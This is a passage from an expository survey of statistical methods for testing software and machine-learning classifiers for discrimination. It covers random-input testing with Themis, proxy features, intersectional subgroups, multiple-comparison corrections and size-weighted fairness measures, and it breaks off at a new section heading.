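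The starting assumption determines who benefits from a lack of evidence. For external audits, Singh and colleagues recommend starting from the assumption above, that the gap is within the tolerance, so that rejecting it means the model is unfair. A company that checks its own model may prefer to start from the opposite assumption, that the gap exceeds the tolerance. If the data contradict that assumption, the company can conclude that the model is fair.

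The difference is greatest in small samples. If the tester had drawn only 50 applicants from each group and found the same rates, the interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.34. At a tolerance of 0.2, that is too little evidence for the external auditor to call the program unfair or for the company to call it fair. A company that ran the external auditor's test on itself could make an unfair program pass simply by testing very few applicants. Since random inputs are easy to generate, it seems reasonable to expect a developer who claims that a program is fair to meet the stricter standard.

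The same approach works for ratios. To test the four-fifths rule, the tester calculates the lower rate minus 0.8 times the higher one and checks whether the interval around the result lies entirely below zero. If there are many subgroups, the tester also has to correct for the number of comparisons.

### How practitioners choose measures

Some developers do not get as far as choosing a threshold. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people who worked on AI projects at a large South American software company, including data scientists, programmers, designers and testers. Most of their fairness testing was improvised, and data scientists and programmers did much of it with little involvement from the professional testers.

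The measures the interviewees named were mostly accuracy, precision and recall, which describe how often a model is right. Some also used A/B tests to look for bias against particular groups of users. One participant said the team did not always have clear metrics, which made bias hard to identify. Another warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced. Several said pressure to deliver quickly had limited their testing.

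A program can be equally accurate for every group and still have a large gap between their approval rates. Suppose a bank has 100 purple and 100 green applicants, and 60 in each group would repay a loan. Its program approves all 60 purple applicants who would repay and 10 who would not. It approves only 50 of the green applicants who would repay and none of the others. The program makes the right decision for 90% of applicants in each group, but it approves 70% of purple applicants and 50% of green ones.

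The study covers only one company, and its four projects were quite different from a loan program. They involved translating sign language, modelling equipment for the energy industry, using language models in education and recognising faces. In sign language translation and face recognition, people mainly want the system to be right, so comparing error rates between groups makes more sense than comparing rates of a favourable outcome. De Souza Santos and colleagues note that the right threshold for a violation can also depend heavily on the context. The interviewees therefore had more difficulty with what to measure than with where to set a limit.

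## Do uniformly random inputs tell us about real people?

Uniformly random inputs show how a program responds to its features, but not how often real people get each decision. The gap between groups of real applicants can be much larger or smaller than the group score.

Themis draws every value of a feature equally often, however rare it is in reality. Yu (2023) notes in *FairLay-ML* that most people in the census data come from the United States. The data has about 40 countries, so only about one in 40 of Themis's random applicants would be American.

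Themis also draws each feature separately, which removes any connection between them. A random applicant can be under 20 and have spent 30 years in the same job. With many features, random applicants hardly ever match real ones. Thirteen features with five values each allow 1.2 billion combinations, and the 45,000 people in the census data could account for at most one in 27,000 of them.

### Three programs with misleading scores

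Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. Income has two values, high and low, so half of the random applicants of each race have a high income. The lender approves 50% of each race, and the group score for race is 0. But among the lender's real applicants, 60% of purple people and 30% of green people have high incomes, so the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. The causal score for race is 0 on both sets of applicants, because changing someone's race never changes the decision.

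The opposite can also happen. Suppose a schema has four age brackets (under 20, 20 to 39, 40 to 59, and 60 or over) and four brackets for years in the current job (under 10, 10 to 19, 20 to 29, and 30 or more). Four of the 16 combinations describe people who would have started work before age ten. A second program denies green applicants in those four combinations and approves everyone else. It approves 100% of random purple applicants and 75% of random green ones, so the group score is 0.25. No real applicant is worse off, because nobody fits those combinations. A trained model could easily behave like this, since it has no examples of such people to learn from.

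A third program denies green applicants aged 20 to 39 with less than ten years in their job, and approves everyone else. This is only one of 16 combinations of age and job tenure, so the group score is about 0.06. But if half of the real applicants of each race are in that combination, the real gap in approval rates is 50 points.

| Program | Group score on random inputs | Gap among real applicants | Causal score on random inputs |
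|---|---|---|---|
| Approves high incomes only | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Denies green applicants in four impossible combinations | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Denies green applicants in one common combination | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

We can split the real gap into two parts. As before, S(a, u) is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, where a is the applicant's race and u the other features. Let P(u | a) be the share of real applicants of race a who have those other features. For purple (p) and green (g) applicants, summing over all values of u,

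real gap = Σ P(u | g) [S(p, u) − S(g, u)] + Σ [P(u | p) − P(u | g)] S(p, u).

The first sum is the effect of race itself. It measures how much the approval rate of real green applicants would rise if the program treated them as purple. The second sum comes from differences between the two groups in income and other features. For the lender that uses only income, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.30. For the third program, the first is 0.50 and the second is 0.

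Uniform sampling makes the second part zero and gives every combination equal weight in the first. A tester with real records can measure the first part directly by running the program on each green applicant and on a purple copy of that applicant. Subtracting the first part from the real gap gives the second.

### Stand-ins for race

Income acts as a proxy, or stand-in, for race in the first program because the two are connected among real applicants.

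Amazon's same-day delivery areas are a real example. In April 2016, Bloomberg compared them with census-style population data and found that Black residents of Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington were about half as likely as white residents to live where the service was available (MIT Technology Review, 2016). In Boston, only three ZIP codes lacked the service, all in Roxbury, where about 59% of residents were Black and 15% were white, according to Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury*. An Amazon vice president told Bloomberg that demographics played no role.

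Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had used race. According to GeekWire, a company spokesman said Amazon had first looked for ZIP codes with many members of Prime, its paid subscription service. The concentration of Prime members thus worked as a stand-in for race.

A test with uniformly random inputs would not have detected this discrimination before release, though Galhotra and colleagues write that Themis could have. If the schema listed each ZIP code's racial make-up and concentration of Prime members, Themis would draw the two independently, and the group score for race would be 0. The tester would have had to measure apparent discrimination on the actual ZIP codes. Themis can do this, but Galhotra and colleagues did not evaluate that use.

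Some stand-ins may be justified. ABC News' *Lawsuit* reports that in a later dispute over slow deliveries to two mostly Black ZIP codes in Washington, Amazon said it wanted to work with the city's attorney general to reduce crime and improve safety there. A test can show that a delivery rule affects one group more than another, but not whether the reason for the rule justifies it.

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, propose that a regulator should make that decision. A bank could ask the regulator to allow the use of salary, for example, by showing that it could not run a lending business without it. The regulator would then check whether the inputs it had not allowed gave away an applicant's race or gender. For a sensitive value x and any combination y of those inputs, the check is

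|P(x) − P(x | y)| / sd < ε,

where sd is the standard deviation of the sensitive feature and ε is a limit set by the regulator.

Suppose half of the income-only lender's applicants are purple and half are green. Among applicants with high incomes, two thirds are purple (60 out of every 90). The difference between two thirds and one half, divided by the standard deviation of 0.5, is about 0.33. With a limit of 0.1, income would count as a forbidden stand-in unless the regulator had allowed it. Among uniformly random applicants, the result would be 0.

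The regulator also has to check features in combination. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, men and women are equally likely to own a pet, but pet ownership is closely related to salary among men and unrelated to it among women. Pet ownership alone then gives no information about gender, but pet ownership and salary together do.

Another of their examples shows that a random test can miss discrimination entirely. A bank converts all salaries into its own currency and secretly replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321, and the program can base every decision on gender without using the gender field. In Themis's random applicants, the last digit is unrelated to gender. Changing the gender field also leaves the salary unchanged, so both scores are 0.

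Chockler and Halpern point out that whether a feature is a stand-in depends on the data as well as the software. So they want the regulator to use the bank's own applicants and test only combinations that actually occur. They acknowledge that these applicants may not represent the wider population, because people choose whether to apply, and that some combinations will have too few people for a reliable result.

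### The case for random inputs

Galhotra and colleagues defend using all possible inputs by arguing that a restricted set can hide discrimination. Suppose all of a bank's customers are employed, and its program approves unemployed purple applicants but denies unemployed green ones. A test on the bank's customers would find no discrimination. If the bank later accepted applications from unemployed people, it would start to discriminate without any change to the program. Testing with random inputs would reveal the problem in advance.

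Records can also be incomplete because of discrimination. If green people with small savings know that the bank will refuse them, they may stop applying, and the records will lack the people the program treats unfairly.

To test for a particular population, testers can give Themis either a set of test inputs or an operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in real use. The profile has to include correlations between features. If the income-only lender's tester entered only the overall share of applicants with high incomes, 45%, Themis would use it for both races and again find no gap. The tester would have to enter 60% for purple applicants and 30% for green ones.

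Themis gives no confidence figure for these tests, although it could report the sampling error. With 500 real applicants of each race, the lender's 30-point gap would have a margin of error of about 6 points at 95% confidence. That margin would be useful as long as the tester remembered that it did not cover errors in the choice of applicants.

Read literally, the 2017 definition of apparent causal discrimination requires both an applicant and the altered copy to belong to the chosen set. A bank with 20 features on file will rarely have two customers who are identical except for race, so the score would be close to 0 for almost any program. A better method starts with a real customer and allows an invented copy.

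### Comparing random inputs with real records

Yu's thesis compares Themis's scores with a fairness measure computed on real data. It uses models from Parfait-ML, a tool that trains many versions of a model with different settings and records how accurate and fair each one is. Parfait-ML measures unfairness by the average odds difference, which is the average of two gaps between groups. For a lender, these are the gap in approval rates among creditworthy applicants and the gap in approval rates among uncreditworthy applicants.

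Suppose the income-only lender has 100 applicants of each race. All the high-income applicants would repay a loan, and so would 20 low-income applicants in each group. The lender approves 60 of the 80 creditworthy purple applicants (75%) and 30 of the 50 creditworthy green ones (60%). It approves no uncreditworthy applicants, so the average odds difference is (0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.075.

This calculation requires the tester to know who would have repaid, which is impossible for Themis's invented applicants. A second model could predict repayment, but the test would then measure how far the two models' outputs differ, and any bias in the second model would affect the result.

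Yu studied 24 cases, covering four types of model and six combinations of dataset and sensitive feature. In each case, Yu compared the models with the largest and smallest average odds difference. Yu reports that Themis's group score was higher for the less fair model in 20 of the 24 cases, but in the published scores it was higher in 18, tied in two and lower in four. In three of those four, the difference was 0.003 or less, which could be sampling error.

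The comparison was often easy, though. In nine of the 18 successes, the fairer model had a gap of exactly zero on both measures. These models probably gave everyone the same prediction, since different types of model trained on the same data had identical accuracy. Any method would rank such a model as fairer.

Individual models show larger disagreements:

| Model | Sensitive feature | Average odds difference on real data | Themis group score | Themis causal score |
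|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, census | Gender | 0.186 | 0.207 | 0.203 |
| Logistic regression, census | Gender | 0.120 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Random forest, bank customers | Age | 0.011 | 0.144 | 0.272 |

The logistic regression is a real counterpart to the income-only lender. It makes little use of gender itself but gives weight to whether a person is a "husband", which indicates gender in the census data and not in random inputs. When Yu merged "husband" and "wife" into one value and retrained the model, the average odds difference fell from 0.120 to 0.057 with no loss of accuracy.

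For the bank's random forest, the random inputs show a much larger gap than the real data. This may be partly because one measure compares errors and the other compares favourable-outcome rates.

Yu also found that a causal test detected no discriminatory inputs for 35 of 72 models when it used real records, and for 50 when it used random inputs. Yu concludes that uniform sampling is a poor basis for causal testing, but Themis may have stopped too early. Yu describes samples of 50,000 random applicants, yet the smallest non-zero scores in the thesis are 0.0097, 0.0138 and 0.0169, which match 1/103, 2/145 and 3/177. At 99% confidence and a margin of 0.025, Themis's rule would stop a test after 103, 145 or 177 applicants if it had found one, two or three cases respectively. If the tests did stop this early, one that found no cases would have ended after at most 103 applicants, too few to rule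 out a causal score of almost 3%.

Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence*, tested whether the subgroups that Themis finds are also the ones a model treats badly in real data. They first ran Themis on a model and noted the feature values of the subgroup it identified as discriminated against. They then took all real records with those values and calculated

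score = favourable-outcome rate of everyone else − favourable-outcome rate of the subgroup.

Bajaj and colleagues used 48,842 records from the census data, 1,000 from the German credit data and 6,172 from the COMPAS data on reoffending. They resampled each dataset ten times and tried three versions of Themis, with 100, 500 or 1,000 random inputs per combination of values. Subgroups could use up to two, four, six or eight features and had to contain at least 10%, 25% or 45% of the records.

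Bajaj and colleagues plotted the results and report that Themis's scores were substantially lower than those of their own method, which searches the real records directly. They attribute the difference to Themis's use of artificial inputs. In separate case studies with up to five features and a minimum share of 45%, their method found subgroups with scores of 0.40 on the census data, 0.22 on the credit data and 0.45 on COMPAS.

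The experiment does not isolate that cause. Each method had 5,000 seconds, and Themis was usually the slowest, so some of its results came from unfinished searches. Themis also had to divide numerical features into three brackets and define a subgroup by one combination of values, while the new method could combine features more freely. An exhaustive search of the real records used no artificial inputs, yet it scored much lower than the new method in most cases. To measure the effect of the inputs alone, Bajaj and colleagues would have had to run the same search on both random and real applicants.

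### Sampling near real records

TestSGD, the tool for finding subgroups that a neural network treats differently, compromises between random inputs and real records. To generate an applicant, it picks a real record from the subgroup and raises or lowers one randomly chosen non-sensitive feature, by 1 for a whole number or 0.01 for a decimal. It does the same for people outside the subgroup. The new applicants keep most of the connections between features, and the tester can generate more applicants than there are records.

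This method needs real data as well as an input schema, and it cannot find discrimination far from the existing records. It also makes small samples look larger than they are. Zhang and colleagues used 600 records from the German credit data and generated at least 1,000 applicants per subgroup. A subgroup with 5% of the records has 30 people, so TestSGD would make about 33 near-copies of each. These add little new information about the population. If the favourable-outcome rate were 70%, the formula would give a margin of about 3 points for 1,000 independent applicants, but the margin for 30 people is about 16 points.

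Zhang and colleagues ran both tools on the same networks. These are the largest gaps they report:

| Data | Themis | TestSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 26.6% | 20.2% |
| Bank customers | 8.4% | 38.2% |
| German credit | 17.1% | 21.9% |
| COMPAS | 67.3% | 62.4% |
| Law students | 13.5% | 15.0% |

Themis compares the two most extreme subgroups, while TestSGD compares one subgroup with everyone else. If both tools used the same inputs and brackets, Themis's exact score could not be lower than TestSGD's, because the rate for everyone else is an average of the other subgroups' rates and cannot lie outside their range. But Themis's score is lower on three of the five datasets. Sampling error could explain the small differences on the credit and law data, but not the 30-point difference on the bank data.

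The largest gaps that the two tools found are hard to apply to real people. On COMPAS, Themis compared Native American girls and women aged 10 to 19 with men aged 60 to 69 in the "other race" category, and probably few real defendants belong to either subgroup. For the bank, TestSGD compared customers under 90 with those aged 90 or over. It required a minimum size only for the under-90 group, so the 41.5% rate for the oldest customers may come from near-copies of a handful of people.

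## What is missed when subgroups are defined by many features?

Suppose a lender approves every green man and every purple woman, and denies everyone else. Among random applicants, half of each race and half of each gender get a loan, so the group score is 0 for race and 0 for gender. For race and gender together, the score is 1, because the lender approves everyone in two of the four subgroups and nobody in the other two.

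*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses almost the same example to introduce the term "fairness gerrymandering", named after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. A classifier with this fault seems to treat every group on the tester's list fairly, but treats some combination of those groups badly. This can happen without anyone intending it.

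Measures that use the right answers can fail in the same way. Suppose half of the applicants in each subgroup would not repay a loan. Of those who would not repay, the lender approves half of the men, half of the women and half of each race, but it approves all of the green men and none of the green women.

The causal test detects this lender's discrimination. Changing race alone reverses the decision for every applicant, so the causal score for race is 1. But that score does not show that the lender rejects green women and purple men, and an auditor who has only records of past decisions cannot run the test.

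### Evidence from trained models

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, looked for the same fault in trained models. They used four datasets, on bar exam results, students' grades, incomes, and violent crime in US communities. They trained some of the models with a standard method that makes false positive rates roughly equal between groups defined by one protected feature at a time. (The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that a model labels positive.) When they searched these models for subgroups defined by several protected features, they often found substantial differences in false positive rates.

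The datasets were small (396 to 2,053 records), and the search used the training records. The differences are real for those records, but some might disappear among new people.

In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) cite a study of commercial image classifiers by Buolamwini and Gebru, which found larger differences between combinations of gender and skin tone than the sum of the differences for each feature alone. Němeček and colleagues add that recent audits still mostly ignore such combinations.

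### Extending the example to many features

The lender's rule extends to any number of features. With k features, each coded 0 or 1, the lender approves an applicant if the values add up to an even number. If a tester fixes fewer than k features, at least one remains free. That feature is 0 for half of the random applicants and 1 for the other half, and changing it changes whether the sum is even. Exactly half of each subgroup therefore gets a loan. The group score is 0 for every set of fewer than k features and 1 for the full set.

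With ten such features, a search by group score would test all 1,022 smaller sets and find nothing before it reached the full set. A trained model is unlikely to follow this rule exactly, but a weaker version would be just as hard to detect. If the lender approved 60% of applicants with an even sum and 40% of those with an odd sum, every smaller set would still score 0 and the full set would score 0.2.

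The obvious response is to test the full set straight away. The table shows how much testing this requires at 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05, when a subgroup needs up to 664 runs. The figures apply when the program also has other features, which Themis draws at random.

| Two-valued features | Full combinations | Runs needed | Subgroups over all feature sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2,656 | 8 |
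| 5 | 32 | 21,248 | 242 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 680,000 | 59,048 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 696 million | about 3.5 billion |

For a program that runs in a millisecond, ten features take about 11 minutes and twenty take eight days.

The last column includes subgroups that fix only some of the features. Each feature can have either of its values or stay unspecified, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 descriptions for ten features. One of these specifies no features and describes the whole population, which leaves 59,048 subgroups. The 680,000 runs are enough to estimate all of their approval rates, because a subgroup that fixes fewer features consists of full combinations of equal size, and its rate is the average of theirs. Sampling each subgroup separately would take up to 39 million runs.

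The number of combinations grows faster when features have more than two values. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical European audit with three two-valued features, a three-valued gender feature, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. This gives 2³ × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 full combinations, even without age. Themis would need up to 1.7 million runs.

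According to Kearns and colleagues, the main difficulty is computation, not the amount of data. Each person belongs to many subgroups, so one dataset can serve for all of them, and the size it needs grows only in proportion to the number of features. But the number of subgroups to check doubles with each new two-valued feature. They prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always find a badly treated subgroup in time polynomial in the number of features. Practical search methods can still work well on particular datasets.

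### Why more subgroups produce a larger measured gap

Even when a tester can sample every subgroup, the group score increasingly overstates the gap between them as the number of subgroups grows, because it uses only the highest and lowest estimates. The size of this error depends on the standard error of each estimate.

For a program that approves exactly half of every subgroup, the standard error after 664 runs is √(0.25/664), or 1.94 percentage points. For two independent estimates, the average distance between the higher and the lower is 1.13 standard errors. For ten it is 3.08, and for a hundred it is 5.02. The true gap is always zero, but the average measured gap is not:

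| Subgroups | Average measured gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 percentage points |
| 10 | 6 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 percentage points |
| 1,024 | 13 percentage points |

At a discrimination threshold of 5%, Themis would usually report this program for ten subgroups and almost always for a hundred.

The error is smaller when one subgroup stands out. If a program approves 23% of applicants in one subgroup and 65% in each of nine others, the lowest estimate will almost always come from that first subgroup, and it has no bias. The error comes only from the highest of the other nine estimates, which is about 3 points too high on average, so the measured gap is about 45 points instead of 42.

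Lum and colleagues found the same upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the largest distance from the average. They point out that this bias can also distort comparisons between features. If a model's performance varies equally across 15 age groups and 40 languages, and the same number of people is divided evenly among the groups in each case, the measured differences will be larger for language. A developer might then work on the wrong problem, or give up accuracy to remove a difference that does not exist.

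### Correcting the variance

The variance of the rates, which Lum and colleagues prefer to the range, is also too high on average, but by a known amount. If there are K subgroups with estimated rates Y₁, …, Y_K and standard errors σ₁, …, σ_K, then

average measured variance = true variance + (σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/K.

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. In the example above, that term is 0.25/664, or about 0.0004, and the corrected variance averages zero for any number of subgroups.

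A common way to measure the uncertainty of the result is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and repeats the calculation on each. Each new sample contains the random error of the original data and a second error from the redrawing, so its correction must be about twice as large as for the original data.

Lum and colleagues tested this in simulations with 100 groups and 5,000 people. They checked how often an interval with a nominal confidence of 95% contained the true variance:

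| Groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true rates, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal true rates, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal true rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal true rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They also trained a classifier on the Adult census data and compared its true positive rate (the share of high earners it correctly identifies) across five racial groups and eight age groups. Without a correction, the differences were statistically significant for both race and age. With the double correction, the intervals included zero. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test data and the smallest age group 0.1% (about 15 people). Only the high earners in each group count towards the true positive rate. The data may therefore be too sparse to show a difference, so the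 result does not prove that the classifier treats the groups equally.

The corrected variance replaces the group score with a different measure, and a tester who looked only at the variance could easily overlook one subgroup that the program treats badly. If a program approves 23% of one subgroup and 65% of each of the other 1,023, the group score is 0.42, but the standard deviation of the rates is only 1.3 percentage points. Retesting the subgroups with the highest and lowest measured rates on fresh inputs keeps the focus on the worst case and takes at most 1,328 more runs.

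### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

A tester who wants to know which subgroups fare badly has to look at each rate, which raises the problem of multiple comparisons. If a fair program has 1,024 subgroups and the tester checks each for a difference at the 5% level, about 51 will look unfair by chance. Themis's margins have the same problem, since at 99% confidence about ten of 1,024 estimates will differ from the true rate by more than the margin.

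The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of comparisons. For 1,024 subgroups and an overall confidence of 99%, each estimate may have only about a one in 100,000 chance of missing by more than the margin. The multiplier z in the margin formula rises from 2.58 to about 4.42, and each subgroup needs up to 1,955 runs instead of 664. The total is about two million runs on randomly generated inputs, which take 33 minutes at a millisecond each. With 99% confidence, every estimated rate is then within 5 percentage points of its true value, and the group score is within 10.

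With real records, the auditor cannot just draw more people, so a less wasteful method is valuable. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to set a bound for each subgroup in such a way that all the bounds hold together. Their method takes account of the overlap between subgroups, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. To find a lower bound for each subgroup's difference from a target, such as the overall rate, an auditor does the following:

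1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, and recalculate every subgroup's difference.
2. Compare each result with the original estimate, and rescale the deviation so that small subgroups, whose estimates naturally vary more, do not dominate.
3. Record the largest rescaled deviation among all the subgroups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that the largest deviation exceeds in only 5% of the samples.
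5. Convert this value back to each subgroup's own scale and subtract it from the subgroup's original estimate.

Because step 3 uses the largest deviation, the result accounts for the auditor checking many subgroups. Smaller subgroups have wider margins. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, halving a subgroup's size widens its margin by about 41%, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below a minimum share that the auditor chooses, such as 1% of the records, halving the size makes the margin four times as wide, so the bounds for very small subgroups give almost no information.

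The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations with a target of 90%, all the bounds held simultaneously in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 records, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600 records.

Cherian and Candès use a more lenient standard for raising an alarm than for certifying that a model is fair, because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false alarm. For alarms, they control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor calculates a p-value for each of m subgroups and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To limit the rate to 10%, the auditor finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m, and flags the subgroups with the first k p-values.

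An audit applied this method to COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, using records of 6,781 defendants and about 50 subgroups defined by race, sex and age. It flagged subgroups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average. Earlier work had found that COMPAS wrongly labels Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The new audit traced this difference to younger Black defendants. It also flagged nearly every other subgroup under 25, so a test for race alone would have missed much of the pattern.

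Which subgroups are flagged depends on the measure of fairness. The makers of COMPAS argue that a high-risk label should mean the same for everyone, so the share of people labelled high-risk who go on to reoffend should be equal across groups. Using this measure, Cherian and Candès flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25, who reoffended less often than their labels implied.

### Small groups in real records

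Unlike Themis, an auditor of real decisions cannot generate the missing members of a subgroup. The Adult data has 48,842 people, but Lum and colleagues report that some groups defined by race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and that many defined by race and ten-year age bracket contain only one. Dividing the Adult records equally among the 2,592 subgroups in the European example would put about 19 people in each.

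For a group of 50 people with an approval rate near one half, the margin of error at 99% confidence is 18 percentage points. A violation reported for such a group may be just noise, as Ferrara warns. Some groups are also below the minimum size that Ferrara and colleagues calculated for proving discrimination.

Himmelreich and colleagues describe the resulting choice as a dilemma. A measure that takes the estimates for small groups at face value becomes meaningless. For example, a model's accuracy for a group of one person is always 0% or 100%. Relaxing the standard for small groups avoids this problem, but makes the measure morally inadequate, because those groups often include the people the audit is supposed to protect.

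Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups may further marginalise people who are already disadvantaged. Němeček and colleagues also consider ignoring small groups inadequate for reducing bias, but see value in checking the groups that are large enough.

### Weighting by group size

The main example of a relaxed standard is the definition that Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2017. It multiplies each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of the population:

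size-weighted gap = share of the population × |overall approval rate − subgroup's approval rate|.

A program satisfies the definition if this product does not exceed a tolerance γ for any subgroup. In the opening example, green men make up a quarter of the applicants and their approval rate is 100%, compared with 50% overall. Their size-weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125.

Weighting each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of the population solves the estimation problem. In a dataset of 10,000 people, a subgroup with a 1% share has 100 members, and the standard error of its approval rate is about 5 percentage points. Multiplying by 0.01 reduces this to 0.05 points. A small subgroup's weighted gap is easy to estimate precisely because the small weight keeps it from ever being large.

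Weighting also changes which subgroup counts as the worst treated. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers and approves 63.55% of them:

| Subgroup | Customers | Approval rate | Distance from overall rate | Size-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple men | 4,000 | 70% | 6.45 points | 0.026 |
| Purple women | 3,900 | 65% | 1.45 points | 0.006 |
| Green men | 2,000 | 50% | 13.55 points | 0.027 |
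| Green women | 100 | 20% | 43.55 points | 0.004 |

The group score is 0.5, the difference between the approval rates of purple men and green women. Green men have the largest weighted gap. Multiplying that gap by the number of customers shows that 271 more green men would get loans if they had the overall approval rate. For green women, the number is 44. The group score doesn't reflect how many people are affected, since it would be the same whether the bank had 100 or 5,000 green women as customers.

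At a tolerance of 0.01, however, green women would not appear in the audit's findings. Himmelreich and colleagues raise this objection. If one group is c times smaller than another, the definition allows its gap to be c times larger. At a tolerance of 0.01, a group with a 20% share may differ from the average by up to 5 points, and a group with a 2% share by up to 50. A group with a share below 1% has no protection, because a gap can never exceed 100 points. Disadvantaged people are often under-represented in data, so a group may also look much smaller than it is.

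Weighting the accuracy gap by the group's share of the records can even discourage a developer from collecting data. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the records. The weighted gap is 0.007, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the developer collects enough data on the group to raise its share to 2%, and the two accuracies stay about the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.014 and the model fails. Himmelreich and colleagues consider this perverse, since more data would usually help the developer improve the model for that group.

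Other measures have the same limitation in a less obvious form. Maximum subgroup discrepancy compares a subgroup's share of the approved applicants with its share of the denied ones. In the opening example, green men are half of the approved applicants and none of the denied, so the discrepancy is 0.5. Němeček and colleagues prove that

discrepancy = size-weighted gap / (overall approval rate × overall denial rate).

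For green men this is 0.125/(0.5 × 0.5), again 0.5. The denominator is the same for every subgroup, so the worst-treated subgroup is always the same under both measures, and both give more weight to large groups.

Weighting gaps by subgroup size has no statistical purpose when inputs are random, because Themis can sample a small subgroup as thoroughly as a large one. The weight can also hide severe discrimination. In the example with ten features, the lender approves everyone in half of the 1,024 full combinations and nobody in the other half. Weighting shrinks each combination's gap from 0.5 to 0.5/1,024, or about 0.0005, so the lender would pass at almost any tolerance even though it could hardly discriminate more.

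A tester could get around this by treating all the denied combinations as one subgroup, which has a share of one half and a weighted gap of 0.25. But that subgroup is everyone the lender denied, and by this standard any program that denies anybody is "unfair" to the people it denies. Kearns and colleagues similarly warn against defining a subgroup after the fact as the people a classifier got wrong. They compare this to overfitting, and require the auditor to decide in advance what kinds of subgroup to consider.

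### Judging each group by a confidence bound

Himmelreich and colleagues propose a way out of the dilemma that holds every group to the same standard. They ask whether a model works well enough for each group, not whether it works equally well for all. For a group of n people on which the model's measured accuracy is m, they calculate

m ± 1.64 √(m(1 − m)/n).

The "pessimist's" score of a model is the smallest lower bound on accuracy across all groups. The model probably reaches at least this accuracy for every group. The "optimist's" score is the smallest upper bound, the highest level consistent with the data.

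Suppose a model is 75% accurate for a group of 1,000 people and 80% accurate for a group of 50. The bounds are about 73% and 77% for the large group, and 71% and 89% for the small one. The optimist's score is the large group's upper bound, 77%. The pessimist's score is the small group's lower bound, 71%, although the model's measured accuracy is higher for that group. A developer can raise the pessimist's score by collecting more data on the small group, an incentive that size weighting doesn't provide.

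A developer could in principle raise the optimist's score by using less data, because less data means a higher upper bound. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this on 18 public datasets by training models on increasing amounts of data about the group that determined the score. Both scores tended to rise as the data increased.

The formula still fails for the smallest groups. If a group has one person and the model gets that person wrong, m is 0, the margin is 0, and both scores fall to 0. The same flaw makes Themis stop too early when all its first decisions agree. The Wilson interval would give a range from 0 to 73% for such a group, which better reflects what one person can show. The formula also does not correct for multiple comparisons, which the paper treats separately. With 2,592 groups, about 130 of the lower bounds would be too high.

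A minimum standard works better for accuracy than for approval rates. A lender that approves 95% of purple applicants and 60% of green ones would meet a 50% minimum for every group, even though the two rates differ by 35 points. An auditor who objects to that gap needs a measure that compares the groups.

### Subgroups that the brackets cut in two

All of these methods can miss a badly treated group if the tester's brackets divide it. Suppose a program denies everyone aged 35 to 44 and approves everyone else between 20 and 59. The tester lists each age as a separate value but compares only two brackets, 20 to 39 and 40 to 59. The program denies five of the 20 ages in each bracket, so both have an approval rate of 75% and the group score is 0. If the schema contains only one typical age per bracket, such as 30 and 50, Themis never runs the program on anyone it would deny, so the causal score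 is also 0.

Comparing individual ages would reveal the problem, but it would replace two subgroups with 40. With ten two-valued features as well, there would be 40,960 subgroups instead of 2,048. The tester could also compare every continuous range of ages, of which there are 820. Galhotra and colleagues leave handling numerical features directly to future work.

Simultaneous bounds make it possible to check many overlapping intervals of a feature. Cherian and Candès demonstrated this with 4,000 simulated records and a model that predicts ranges meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They divided one numerical feature, which ran from 0 to 5, into 1,275 overlapping intervals and bounded the model's success rate in each. With 95% confidence, the success rate was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

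Kearns and colleagues avoid brackets by defining a subgroup as everyone whose weighted sum of the protected features exceeds a cut-off. This allows the boundary to fall at any age, but the subgroup can be hard to describe. Němeček and colleagues prefer simple combinations of values, because a weighted sum can merge parts of several groups. They accept that such combinations require brackets, and note that some cut-offs have a meaning of their own, such as the age of 40 in US employment law.

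## How do later methods find the worst-treated subgroup?

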